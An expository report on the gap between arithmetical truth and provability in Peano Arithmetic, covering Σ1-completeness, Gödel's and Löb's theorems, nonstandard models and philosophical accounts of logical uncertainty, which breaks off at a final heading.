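# Uncertainty about arithmetical truth and uncertainty about provability in Peano Arithmetic

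## The question, and the terms of arithmetic it needs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and much of ordinary mathematics follows from it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that some sentences about the natural numbers are true but have no proof in PA. So when a sentence of arithmetic is unsettled, we can be unsure whether it is true and also unsure whether PA proves it. These two uncertainties are the same for some kinds of sentence, but where they differ, a figure such as "70 percent likely" is ambiguous unless someone says which one it measures.

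Two computer programs illustrate the problem. The first computes a tower of one hundred 3s, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, and prints the first digit of the result. It has a fixed, finite number of multiplications to do, so it is certain to halt, but running it to the end is hopeless in practice. A tower of four 3s already has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a tower of five has more digits than the observable universe could store. The last digit is easy to find, because the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and a short calculation shows that this one is 7. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the first digit.

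The second program checks every possible proof in PA, short ones first, and halts if it finds a proof of the contradiction 0 = 1. If PA is free of contradictions, the program runs forever. If it has run for a million years without halting, we know that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, but there could still be a longer one.

Someone who has the full text of both programs is missing no physical fact about either. Is uncertainty about the outcome the same kind in both cases? Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. The first program fits this definition well, since its answer follows from rules of multiplication that everybody accepts. It is less clear that the accepted rules imply any answer for the second. Explaining this difference further requires some precise terms.

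### Truth and proof

The language of arithmetic has a name for 0, symbols for "the next number after", addition, multiplication and equality, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "every number" and "some number". Other terms are defined from these. For example, a number is prime if it is greater than 1 and is not the product of two smaller numbers. A sentence in this language is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers, which logicians call the standard model. The word "standard" distinguishes them from other structures that also satisfy PA's axioms, which contain all the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than every one of them.

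The axioms of PA state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Two equations define addition (x + 0 = x, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y), and two similar ones define multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for each property that its language can express. It states that if 0 has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether any given formula is one of them.

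A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. Checking a proof takes no genius, even though finding one may. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. No human could read it all, but a small program called the kernel checked the chain of steps for gaps. Lean's axioms are stronger than PA's, but the idea of a proof is the same.

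A sentence is provable if PA proves it, and refutable if PA proves its negation. If PA does neither, the sentence is independent of PA, or equivalently, undecidable in PA. Such a sentence may still be provable from stronger axioms. The logician Rachael Alvir, interviewed by Wolchover in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, points to a footnote in which Gödel stressed that his undecidable sentences are undecidable only relative to one system.

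So truth sorts sentences into two bins and PA sorts them into three.

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but one of them can express the claim that a program halts, because a number can code a program's run. A snapshot of a computer's memory is a finite string of symbols, and any finite string can be converted into a number. A run that ends is a finite list of snapshots, so it can also be written as one string and converted into one number. A number r codes a complete run of a program if it decodes to a list of snapshots in which the first is the correct start, each later one follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and the last is a halt. Addition, multiplication and logic are enough to express this condition, so "the program halts" becomes the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a complete run of the program".

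Proofs can be treated the same way, since a proof is also a finite string that a machine can check. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that the relation "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is computable, and that for any two particular numbers, PA proves that the relation holds if it does and that it fails if it doesn't. "PA proves S" is then short for "some number codes a proof of S".

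### Four kinds of sentence

Logicians grade sentences by how much searching it would take to verify them. The lowest grade contains the bounded sentences, in which every "some number" and "every number" has an upper limit. "Some number between 1 and 100 divides 8,633" is bounded, and trying the candidates in turn settles it (89 does). The claim that the tower of one hundred 3s begins with the digit 7 also counts as bounded here, although strictly PA's language has no short name for a limit that high. This makes no difference in what follows, because the program that computes the digit has exactly one run and that run ends, so PA proves the right digit and refutes the other eight. No bounded sentence is independent of PA, even if nobody could settle it in practice.

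A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma one") has the form "some number has property P", where a computation can check P for any given number. The standard example is "this program halts", which means that some number codes a complete run of the program. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because it can verify a single instance and that is enough to establish the sentence, but a false Σ1 sentence may have no refutation in PA.

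A Π1 sentence ("pi one") has the form "every number has property P", again with a checkable P. It is the denial of a Σ1 sentence, so "this program never halts" and "PA proves no contradiction" are both Π1. The best-known mathematical example is Goldbach's conjecture, from a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true exactly if this program never halts. Running the program could therefore refute the conjecture but could never prove it, however many even numbers it checked.

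Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, in which the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies because it has one prime factor, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). The new theorem follows from Goldbach's conjecture but does not imply it.

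Until recently, the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, would have served just as well, because it has an equivalent Π1 form. It is now a theorem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians put it through several proof-checkers the next day. Its truth is no longer in doubt, but a person could reasonably still be unsure whether PA proves it, because the proof is in Lean, which has axioms that PA lacks.

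Π2 sentences are one level up. They have the form "for every number n there is a number m such that R(n, m)", where R is checkable. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Checking finitely many numbers can neither prove nor refute the conjecture. Finding the pair 17 and 19 confirms it only for values of n below 17. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, but someone who found it could not tell by inspecting it that it was the last.

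Number theorists have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013, and a collaboration lowered it to 246 the following year. In September 2026 Weijie Su of OpenAI announced a bound of 186, with AI supplying key steps. Su said in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture itself remains far off. Even assuming a strong unproved hypothesis, current methods have only reached 6, and getting from 6 to 2 faces a structural obstacle that better numerical work will not remove. The conjecture was still open in early December.

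The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, as in 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. It is also Π2, because it has the form "for every starting number, there is a number of steps that suffices." The conjecture would be false if some starting number led into a loop that avoids 1, which a finite calculation would expose. It would also be false if some starting number led to a sequence that grows without limit, but no finite part of that sequence would show that it never comes down. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists a partial result from September 2026 that at least a fixed fraction of the starting numbers below any sufficiently large limit reach 1, and do so quickly. The full conjecture remains open.

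### Soundness, consistency and the limits of proof

We distinguish three grades of trustworthiness for a theory. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 sentence, so that whenever it proves that a program halts, the program does halt. It is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false claims that a program halts.

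The rest of this report assumes that PA is sound, except where noted. Few mathematicians would dispute this, since the axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic derive only truths from truths. But it is still an assumption, and Gödel's theorems imply that PA cannot prove it.

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Every such theory has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. For PA, the proof uses coding to build a sentence G which PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, some number would code the proof, and PA could verify that number and so prove "PA proves G". PA would also prove the opposite from G, which would make it inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove G. G is therefore true, because it is equivalent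 to "PA does not prove G", and PA cannot refute it because a sound theory does not refute a true sentence. This makes G independent of PA. Adding G as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has another independent sentence of the same kind. Juliette Kennedy, a logician in Wolchover's survey, counts it among the wonders of the subject that no consistent, axiomatizable extension can complete such a blindingly obvious set of axioms.

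The second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. The first half of the argument about G is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G". If PA also proved "PA is consistent", it would prove "PA does not prove G", and therefore G, which the first theorem rules out. Showing that PA can formalize the argument is the laborious part. *The Unprovability of Consistency* reduces it to three conditions on the formula for "PA proves", one of which takes about a dozen pages to verify. The chapter also notes that a proof of PA's consistency within PA would not have been reassuring, since an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency along with everything else.

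We can use the second theorem to show that the three grades differ. Adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA gives a consistent theory, because a contradiction in it would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second theorem rules out. But the new theory is not Σ1-sound, because it proves that the program searching for a contradiction in PA halts, and that program never halts. The theory also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1, even though it proves that some number does.

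The step from Σ1-soundness to soundness needs a subtler example, from ordinary mathematics. Starting with 4, we write it as 2 to the power 2, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1, which gives 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1, which gives 41. We continue by changing 4 to 5, 5 to 6 and so on, each time writing any exponents in the same base as the rest of the number. The numbers grow enormously, but Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence eventually reaches 0 from any starting number. From 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

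Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence that PA does not prove. *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness* (Cheng, 2024) collects it with several other unprovable sentences that have real mathematical content, most of them Π2, and explains a common way of showing that PA cannot prove such sentences. A true Π2 sentence defines a function that takes each number to the smallest partner that works for it. PA can prove that a function always yields a value only if the function's growth stays within a certain limit, so PA cannot prove a sentence whose function grows faster than that. PA still proves each instance of the sentence, such as "the sequence from 4 reaches 0", because each instance is a true Σ1 sentence.

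Cheng also observes that PA proves each of the listed examples equivalent to the statement that PA is Σ1-sound. By a variant of the second theorem, PA together with the denial of Goodstein's theorem is therefore Σ1-sound. Any program that this theory proves to halt does halt, even though its claim about Goodstein sequences is false.

Alan Turing's halting theorem, from 1936, is that no program can take the text of any program, together with an input, and always answer correctly whether that program halts on that input. If such a tester existed, we could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program would take a program's text and use the tester to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. It would then loop forever if the answer was yes and halt if the answer was no. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is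 a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and people often settle particular cases.

PA settles the first digit of the tower, though the proof is too long for anyone to read. If PA is sound, "The contradiction hunter never halts" is true and, by the second incompleteness theorem, independent of PA. Anyone who assumes soundness therefore has no doubt about that program, so it illustrates unprovability but is a poor example of uncertainty. The Goldbach program is a better example because it leaves three possibilities: it halts and PA refutes the conjecture, it runs forever and PA proves that it does, or it runs forever and PA can't prove it. Someone who is 99 percent sure of Goldbach's conjecture has not yet said how that 99 percent divides between the last two.

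## Why a true existential sentence has a proof and a false one may have no refutation

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a fact that logicians call Σ1-completeness. The list of possibilities for the Goldbach program therefore omits a fourth case, in which the program halts but PA has no proof that it does.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it does not prove every true sentence, because Gödel's sentence G is true and has no proof in PA. PA also does not refute every false Σ1 sentence. The negation of G is equivalent to "PA proves G", which is a false Σ1 sentence, and PA would have to prove G to refute it.

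### From a witness to a proof

A witness for the sentence "some number has P" is a number that has P. The proof of Σ1-completeness takes a witness, proves in PA that it has P, and concludes that some number does. Nearly all of the proof is devoted to showing that PA can prove the witness has P. Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness*, part of a free logic textbook, shows this for the simplest sentences first and then for more complicated ones.

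The argument starts with sums and products of particular numbers. In PA, the numeral for n is 0 with n successor signs in front, so 2 is SS0. The equations for addition turn SS0 + SS0 into S(SS0 + S0), then SS(SS0 + 0), then SSSS0, which proves 2 + 2 = 4. Multiplication reduces to addition in a similar way.

PA can then prove or refute any equation between particular numbers. To prove that 2 is not 4, we suppose that SS0 = SSSS0. Different numbers have different successors, so we can remove one S at a time from both sides until we reach 0 = SS0, which contradicts the axiom that 0 is not a successor. Similar arguments prove or refute claims that one particular number is less than another, and PA can also prove or refute any combination of these claims and equations built with "not", "and" and "or".

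PA also proves that every number below 4 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a claim about every number below 4 is equivalent to four separate claims about particular numbers. In this way PA proves every true bounded sentence. It also refutes every false one, because its negation is a true bounded sentence.

Now suppose that "some number has P" is true and that n is a witness. "n has P" is a true bounded sentence, so PA proves it, and "some number has P" follows by a single step of logic. (If checking P takes a long computation, we let the witness code the record of that computation as well, so that what remains to check is bounded.)

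Here is the whole procedure for a small program that starts with 8, halves the number in its memory again and again, and halts when it reaches 1. Its memory holds 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn. These are single digits, so we can code the run as the number 8421. "The program halts" becomes "some number begins with the digit 8, ends with the digit 1, and has each digit before the last equal to twice the next digit". The PA proof goes like this:

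1. Calculate that 8421 = 842 × 10 + 1, that 842 = 84 × 10 + 2, and that 84 = 8 × 10 + 4. This establishes that the digits are 8, 4, 2 and 1.
2. Calculate that 8 = 2 × 4, that 4 = 2 × 2, and that 2 = 2 × 1.
3. Prove that the only digits before the last are the first, second and third, so that these three equations cover all of them.
4. Conclude that 8421 has the required property, and therefore that some number does.

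The proof is a transcript of the run with a justification for every line. A program that halts after a trillion steps has a proof of the same kind, which is long but can be written out mechanically.

None of this used induction. Hetzl's lecture notes *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (Vienna University of Technology, 2026) carry out the argument in Robinson arithmetic (Q), which keeps the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but drops induction. Q is too weak to prove the general law x + y = y + x. To show this, Hetzl adds two elements, a and b, to the natural numbers. Each is its own successor, with a + b = a and b + a = b. Every axiom of Q holds in this structure, but the law fails. Q still proves every particular instance of the law, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2.

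Q already proves every true Σ1 sentence, so even the axioms of set theory cannot prove any additional true ones. Stronger axioms can make the proofs shorter. They can also prove more universal sentences, and a proof that no number has P refutes the Σ1 sentence "some number has P".

Σ1-completeness means that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. It doesn't guarantee that every Σ1 sentence PA proves is true, since an inconsistent theory also proves every true Σ1 sentence, along with every false one. That guarantee requires Σ1-soundness. If PA has both properties, a Σ1 sentence is true if and only if PA proves it. Anyone who accepts that PA is Σ1-sound should therefore assign the same probability to the sentence's truth and its provability.

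Completeness is a theorem, while soundness is an assumption about PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls this assumption 1-consistency and defines it without mentioning truth. A theory is 1-consistent if there is no checkable property P for which it proves "some number has P" and also proves, of each particular number, that the number lacks P. This agrees with the definition in terms of truth. If "some number has P" is false, then each particular number lacks P and the theory proves this case by case, so a theory that also proved the false sentence would not be 1-consistent.

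### A false sentence without a refutation

"PA is inconsistent" is a false Σ1 sentence. A refutation of it would be a proof that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out, so the sentence is independent of PA.

The earlier method breaks down for false Σ1 sentences because one witness is enough to make a Σ1 sentence true, but it is false only if every number fails to be a witness. For example, PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and Hetzl points out that even Q does so. But a proof has finitely many lines, so it cannot cover all the numbers by checking them one at a time.

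A refutation therefore needs a general reason why no number is a witness, and often there is one. For example, suppose a program starts with 8, keeps adding 2, and halts at the first odd number. "This program halts" is false, and PA refutes it by proving by induction that the number in memory is always even. But PA's axioms provide no such reason why "PA is inconsistent" has no witness.

If a Π1 sentence, "every number has P", is false, then "some number lacks P" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it and thereby refutes the original. Any Π1 sentence that PA does not refute is therefore true, including every Π1 sentence independent of PA. This argument needs only Σ1-completeness, so a reader who doubts PA's soundness can still accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same reasoning to explain why people call Gödel's sentence "true but unprovable".

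A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also prove the conjecture. A proof that the twin prime conjecture is independent would not settle whether it is true, because it is a Π2 sentence, and independent Π2 sentences can be true or false. Goodstein's theorem is a true example. We can form a false one by putting an unused "for every number" in front of "PA is inconsistent", which changes the sentence's form but not its truth value.

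With PA sound, these are the combinations that occur:

| Kind of sentence | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | provable | refutable |
| Σ1 | provable | refutable or independent |
| Π1 | provable or independent | refutable |
| Π2 | provable or independent | refutable or independent |

### Why no other theory removes the asymmetry

Suppose we replaced PA with a consistent theory T that has axioms a program can recognise, contains basic arithmetic (Q is enough), and proves every true Π1 sentence. T would then refute every false Σ1 sentence.

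T would also let us decide whether any given program halts. We run the program while listing T's proofs one by one, looking for a proof of "this program never halts". If the program halts, we will see it halt. If it never halts, "this program never halts" is a true Π1 sentence, so T proves it and we will eventually find the proof.

The search through proofs never gives a wrong answer. If T proved "this program never halts" about a program that does halt, then by Σ1-completeness T would also prove that the program halts, so T would be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. The method would therefore always give the right answer, which is impossible by Turing's theorem, so no such T exists.

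This argument shows, without building a self-referential sentence, that every theory of this kind misses infinitely many true Π1 sentences. If T failed to prove "this program never halts" for only finitely many of the programs that never halt, we could list those programs, check the list first, and still decide halting for all programs, which is impossible. We could add the missing sentences as axioms, but the argument applies again as long as a program can recognise the enlarged set of axioms.

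If one program can list the members of a set and another can list everything outside it, we can decide whether something is in the set by running both until one of them lists it. A program can list all the programs that halt, but no program can list all those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the existence of sets like that of the halting programs, which a program can list but not decide, as the essence of the first incompleteness theorem at the most abstract level.

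The same limit appears in ordinary algebra. The MRDP theorem, named after Yuri Matiyasevich, Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, lets us translate "this program halts" into the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution, we can find one by trying numbers, and PA can verify it. But for any theory like T, some equations have no solution even though the theory cannot prove that they have none.

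All the conditions on T are needed. An inconsistent theory proves every true Π1 sentence, but it proves every false one too. The theory that takes all the true Π1 sentences as its axioms is sound and also proves them all, but no program can recognise its axioms, so nobody can check its proofs. T must also include enough arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and Hetzl shows how a program can decide all of them. But addition alone cannot express "this program halts".

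### A device that recognises what PA proves

The argument against T connects proving with halting, which are closely related. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program ever halts. A provability oracle correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence. No computer can imitate either device. The blog post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, argues that either one could be used to do the other's job.

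To answer a halting question with the provability oracle, we ask whether PA proves that the program halts after some number of steps. If the answer is yes, the program halts. If the answer is no, the program never halts, because a program that halted would have a transcript proof like the one we wrote for 8421, however long. Conversely, to find out whether PA proves a sentence, we write a program that searches through all PA proofs and halts if it finds a proof of that sentence, and we ask the halting oracle whether the program halts.

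The second half of the argument works for any theory whose axioms a program can recognise. A halting oracle can therefore also be used to determine what ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, proves. So somebody who knew exactly which sentences PA proves could work out exactly which sentences ZFC proves, even though ZFC is far stronger. This is possible because they would also know which sentences PA doesn't prove, and no program can list exactly those sentences, although one can list PA's theorems.

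One commenter objected that PA never proves that the contradiction hunter, the program that looks for a PA proof of 0 = 1, runs forever. That is true, but the argument relies only on the oracle's report that PA has no proof that the hunter halts. The commenter withdrew the objection.

Other commenters found a real gap in how the post used the "yes" answers. The post concluded that a program halts if PA proves that it halts, because the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms. This assumes that PA is sound. If PA were inconsistent, the oracle would always answer "yes" and be useless. As one comment explains, the argument requires PA to be Σ1-sound, so that we can trust a "yes", and to prove all true bounded sentences, so that we can trust a "no".

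This method needs more than a consistent theory. Adding "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA gives a consistent theory, but that theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA halts. Someone who consulted an oracle for provability in that theory, in the way the post describes, would wrongly conclude that the program halts.

The correction applies to the particular question we put to the oracle, though, and a more careful question requires only consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result: for any consistent theory that contains Q and has recognisable axioms, and any set that a program can list, there is a formula that the theory proves of exactly the set's members. The programs that halt form such a set.

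Let T be the theory and p the program. The method that produced Gödel's sentence also gives us the right question, a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "some number codes a complete run of p, and no smaller number codes a proof of D in T".

Suppose p halts, and let r code its run. If some number below r codes a proof of D in T, then T proves D. Otherwise, the quoted sentence is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it and therefore proves D.

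Suppose p never halts but T proves D, by a proof with code m. T proves that no number up to m codes a run of p. T also proves that m codes a proof of D, so for any number above m there is a smaller number that codes such a proof. Together these refute the quoted sentence, so T also refutes D, which is impossible if T is consistent. T therefore proves D exactly when p halts. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used the same idea of comparing the sizes of codes to show that the first incompleteness theorem needs only consistency.

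Another question in the post is whether some formal system has a provability oracle that no program can replace but that is too weak to settle halting. The discussion ended with a qualified yes. There are sets of numbers that no program can decide but that are strictly less informative than a halting oracle, and one can make a theory whose axioms do little more than list the members of such a set. These theories are artificial, and by the result about consistent theories, none of them can contain Q.

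### What PA proves about its own proofs

PA proves a surprising amount about stronger theories. For example, it proves that the theory consisting of PA and the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that PA is consistent. This is trivial, since the sentence is one of the axioms. PA still does not prove that PA is consistent, because it does not prove "if this theory proves S, then S" when S is that sentence. For most sentences S, PA does not prove this implication even when the theory is PA itself.

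PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. The proof of this fact, called Σ1-completeness, uses only elementary facts about numbers and strings, so we can carry it out inside PA. Hence, for every Σ1 sentence σ, PA proves "if σ, then PA proves σ". Hetzl derives this using induction only for Σ1 properties. The negation of Goldbach's conjecture is a Σ1 sentence, so PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then PA refutes it".

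PA proves the converse, "if PA proves σ, then σ", only if PA proves σ. This follows from a theorem of Martin Löb, which holds for any sentence, not only existential ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb used his theorem to show in 1955 that it does.

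Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves B, then B". Let T be PA with the negation of B as an extra axiom, so that T proves "PA does not prove B". If T were inconsistent, the negation of B would lead to a contradiction in PA, and PA would prove B. T can prove this implication, since PA can, so T proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. So T is inconsistent, and PA proves B.

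*The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a different proof of Löb's theorem, modelled on a paradox due to Haskell Curry, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "is true" with "is provable in PA" makes the reasoning valid and shows what the theorem's assumption contributes.

Let C be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves C, then B". Working inside PA, suppose that PA proves C. Then PA also proves "if PA proves C, then B". Since "PA proves C" is a Σ1 sentence, PA proves it too, and therefore proves B. This shows that if PA proves C, then PA proves B. Combined with the assumption "if PA proves B, then B", this gives "if PA proves C, then B". That sentence is equivalent to C, so PA proves C. PA therefore also proves "PA proves C", and B follows.

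The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which B is 0 = 1. Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only if PA proves 0 = 1.

A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when PA proves it, but PA proves this equivalence for a given Σ1 sentence only if it proves the sentence itself. We would take a PA refutation of Goldbach's conjecture as proof that the conjecture is false, but PA proves "if PA refutes the conjecture, then it is false" only if PA refutes the conjecture.

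PA never proves that a sentence is independent of PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is even one sentence that PA does not prove, PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication. If PA also proved that some particular sentence has no PA proof, it would prove its own consistency. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore have to use an assumption from outside PA.

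### Structures in which PA is inconsistent

Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, because any PA proof of 0 = 1 would also be a proof in the larger theory.

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent theory of this kind is true of some structure. So there is a structure M that satisfies the axioms of PA and contains an element p for which "p codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" holds. PA proves for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves holds in M, so p must be an element of M other than these numbers.

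Each of these nonstandard elements has a successor and a predecessor, so we can count down from p through p − 1 and p − 2 forever without reaching an ordinary number. If we decode p by the usual rules, we get something with a first line, a last line that reads 0 = 1, and a rule of logic to justify each step. But the number of lines is nonstandard, which means there are infinitely many. An ordinary proof must have finitely many lines, so p does not code one and does not show that PA is inconsistent. Hetzl remarks that M is even evidence for the consistency of PA, since an inconsistent theory is not true of any structure.

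Induction does not exclude such elements, because PA has induction axioms only for properties that its language can express, and no formula defines exactly the ordinary numbers in M. If one did, its induction axiom would be false in M, because 0 is ordinary and the successor of every ordinary number is ordinary, but M also has elements that are not ordinary. Since M satisfies all of PA's axioms, there is no such formula.

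Nonstandard structures also explain the asymmetry. A sentence is provable in PA if and only if it holds in every structure that satisfies PA. Every such structure contains the ordinary numbers with their usual sums and products, and the nonstandard ones also contain extra elements. If a Σ1 sentence has an ordinary witness, that number is a witness in every such structure, so the sentence is provable. A true Π1 sentence has no counterexample among the ordinary numbers, but it may have one among the extra elements of some structure, in which case PA does not prove it.

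If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, for instance, then every ordinary even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but some structure satisfying PA contains a nonstandard even element that is not. The sentence "the Goldbach program halts" is true in that structure, where the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps. The program would never halt if someone ran it, but a reasoner who had only PA's theorems could not rule out that it halts, and might reasonably assign that some probability.

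## Logical uncertainty and the proposal to separate it from mathematical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory has little trouble with a sentence that PA leaves open, but it has trouble with one that PA settles and nobody has worked out yet. For example, PA refutes "8,633 is prime", because 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the usual rules of probability require the sentence to have probability 0. Yet for a person who has tried only 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, 40 percent seems a sensible estimate, because about 40 percent of the numbers of that size that pass those three trials are prime.

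### Why the rules leave no room for doubt about a theorem

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets three conditions, stated in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015). Every provable sentence has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B. The conditions apply however long a proof is, and whether or not anyone has found it.

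When PA proves "if A, then B", B is at least as probable as A. This is because PA refutes "A and not B", which therefore has probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Anyone who is certain of PA's axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem, including theorems whose shortest proofs would not fit in the observable universe. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

The statistician Leonard Savage reached the same point by thinking about possible states of the world. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) lists things a person might be uncertain about, beginning with whether a particular egg is rotten. The list also includes the complete decimal expansion of π, which Savage calls a little anomalous because a person could work out any part of it by thinking hard enough. A person can divide their confidence between the egg being rotten and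 its being sound, but there is only one way for the digits of π to be. In a footnote, Savage concludes that a logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", and doubts on that ground that George Pólya's programme for a theory of the probability of conjectures could ever become fully formal. Savage adds that Bruno de Finetti was more optimistic. The footnote does not rule out uncertainty about undecidable propositions.

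The standard defence of coherence is that people with incoherent probabilities lose money on bets. A person who gives 40 percent to "8,633 is prime" should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the sentence is true, and anyone who has factored the number can sell them that ticket at no risk. This is a fair argument for factoring 8,633, but a poor one for trying to factor a 2,000-digit number whose factors no existing computer could find.

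*Logical Uncertainty*, a page on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty by asking whether the googolth digit of π is odd, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. One half seems the right probability. But one of the two answers, odd or even, is false, and a false statement of arithmetic implies every statement, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If the false answer has probability one half, then winning the billion dollars has probability at least one half, and the bet appears to be worth at least 500 million dollars.

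The bettor, however, cannot use that implication. Deriving the billion dollars from the wrong answer requires first deriving a contradiction, which takes a proof of the right answer, and anyone who had that proof would no longer give each answer a probability of one half. A workable theory of such doubts has to distinguish implications that someone has found from those no one has found, which coherence does not do.

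### What the doubt could be about

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a person's probabilities can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and in a 1977 paper he applied them to chess. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, so the player already has all the evidence, but the player's estimate still changes with every line of analysis. For Good, the uncertainty is about how an unfinished analysis will come out.

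Savage returned to π in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), where he considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit. The bettor is still uncertain about the digit, but the practical question is whether to compute it. Complying with the theory requires computing it, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not show it.

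The philosopher Ian Hacking answered in the same issue with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, which replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a given person knows. A sentence then needs probability 1 only if the person knows it, and a person can know A and know that A implies B without having inferred B. The uncertainty is therefore about consequences the person has not yet drawn. In the 1972 edition of his book, Savage cited Hacking's paper as an argument that a formal theory could include "mathematical uncertainty", a phrase he also used for doubts about decidable sentences.

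Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) also relaxes coherence, but by limiting its range. Gaifman's reasoner considers a finite set of sentences at a time, and the probabilities have to cohere only as far as limited deductions within that set can show. Given the deductions within reach, the reasoner is unsure of a plain arithmetical fact, such as whether a certain large number is prime.

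Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane take the opposite course in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They keep the standard of coherence and accept that a person who is unsure of a digit of π falls short of it. They treat the doubt as a defect in the person's probabilities and measure its size by that person's loss that an opponent could guarantee, relative to the stakes.

Hacking's account is closer to how people actually reason, but under it someone who draws very few conclusions can hold almost any probabilities without fault.

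### The definitions in use

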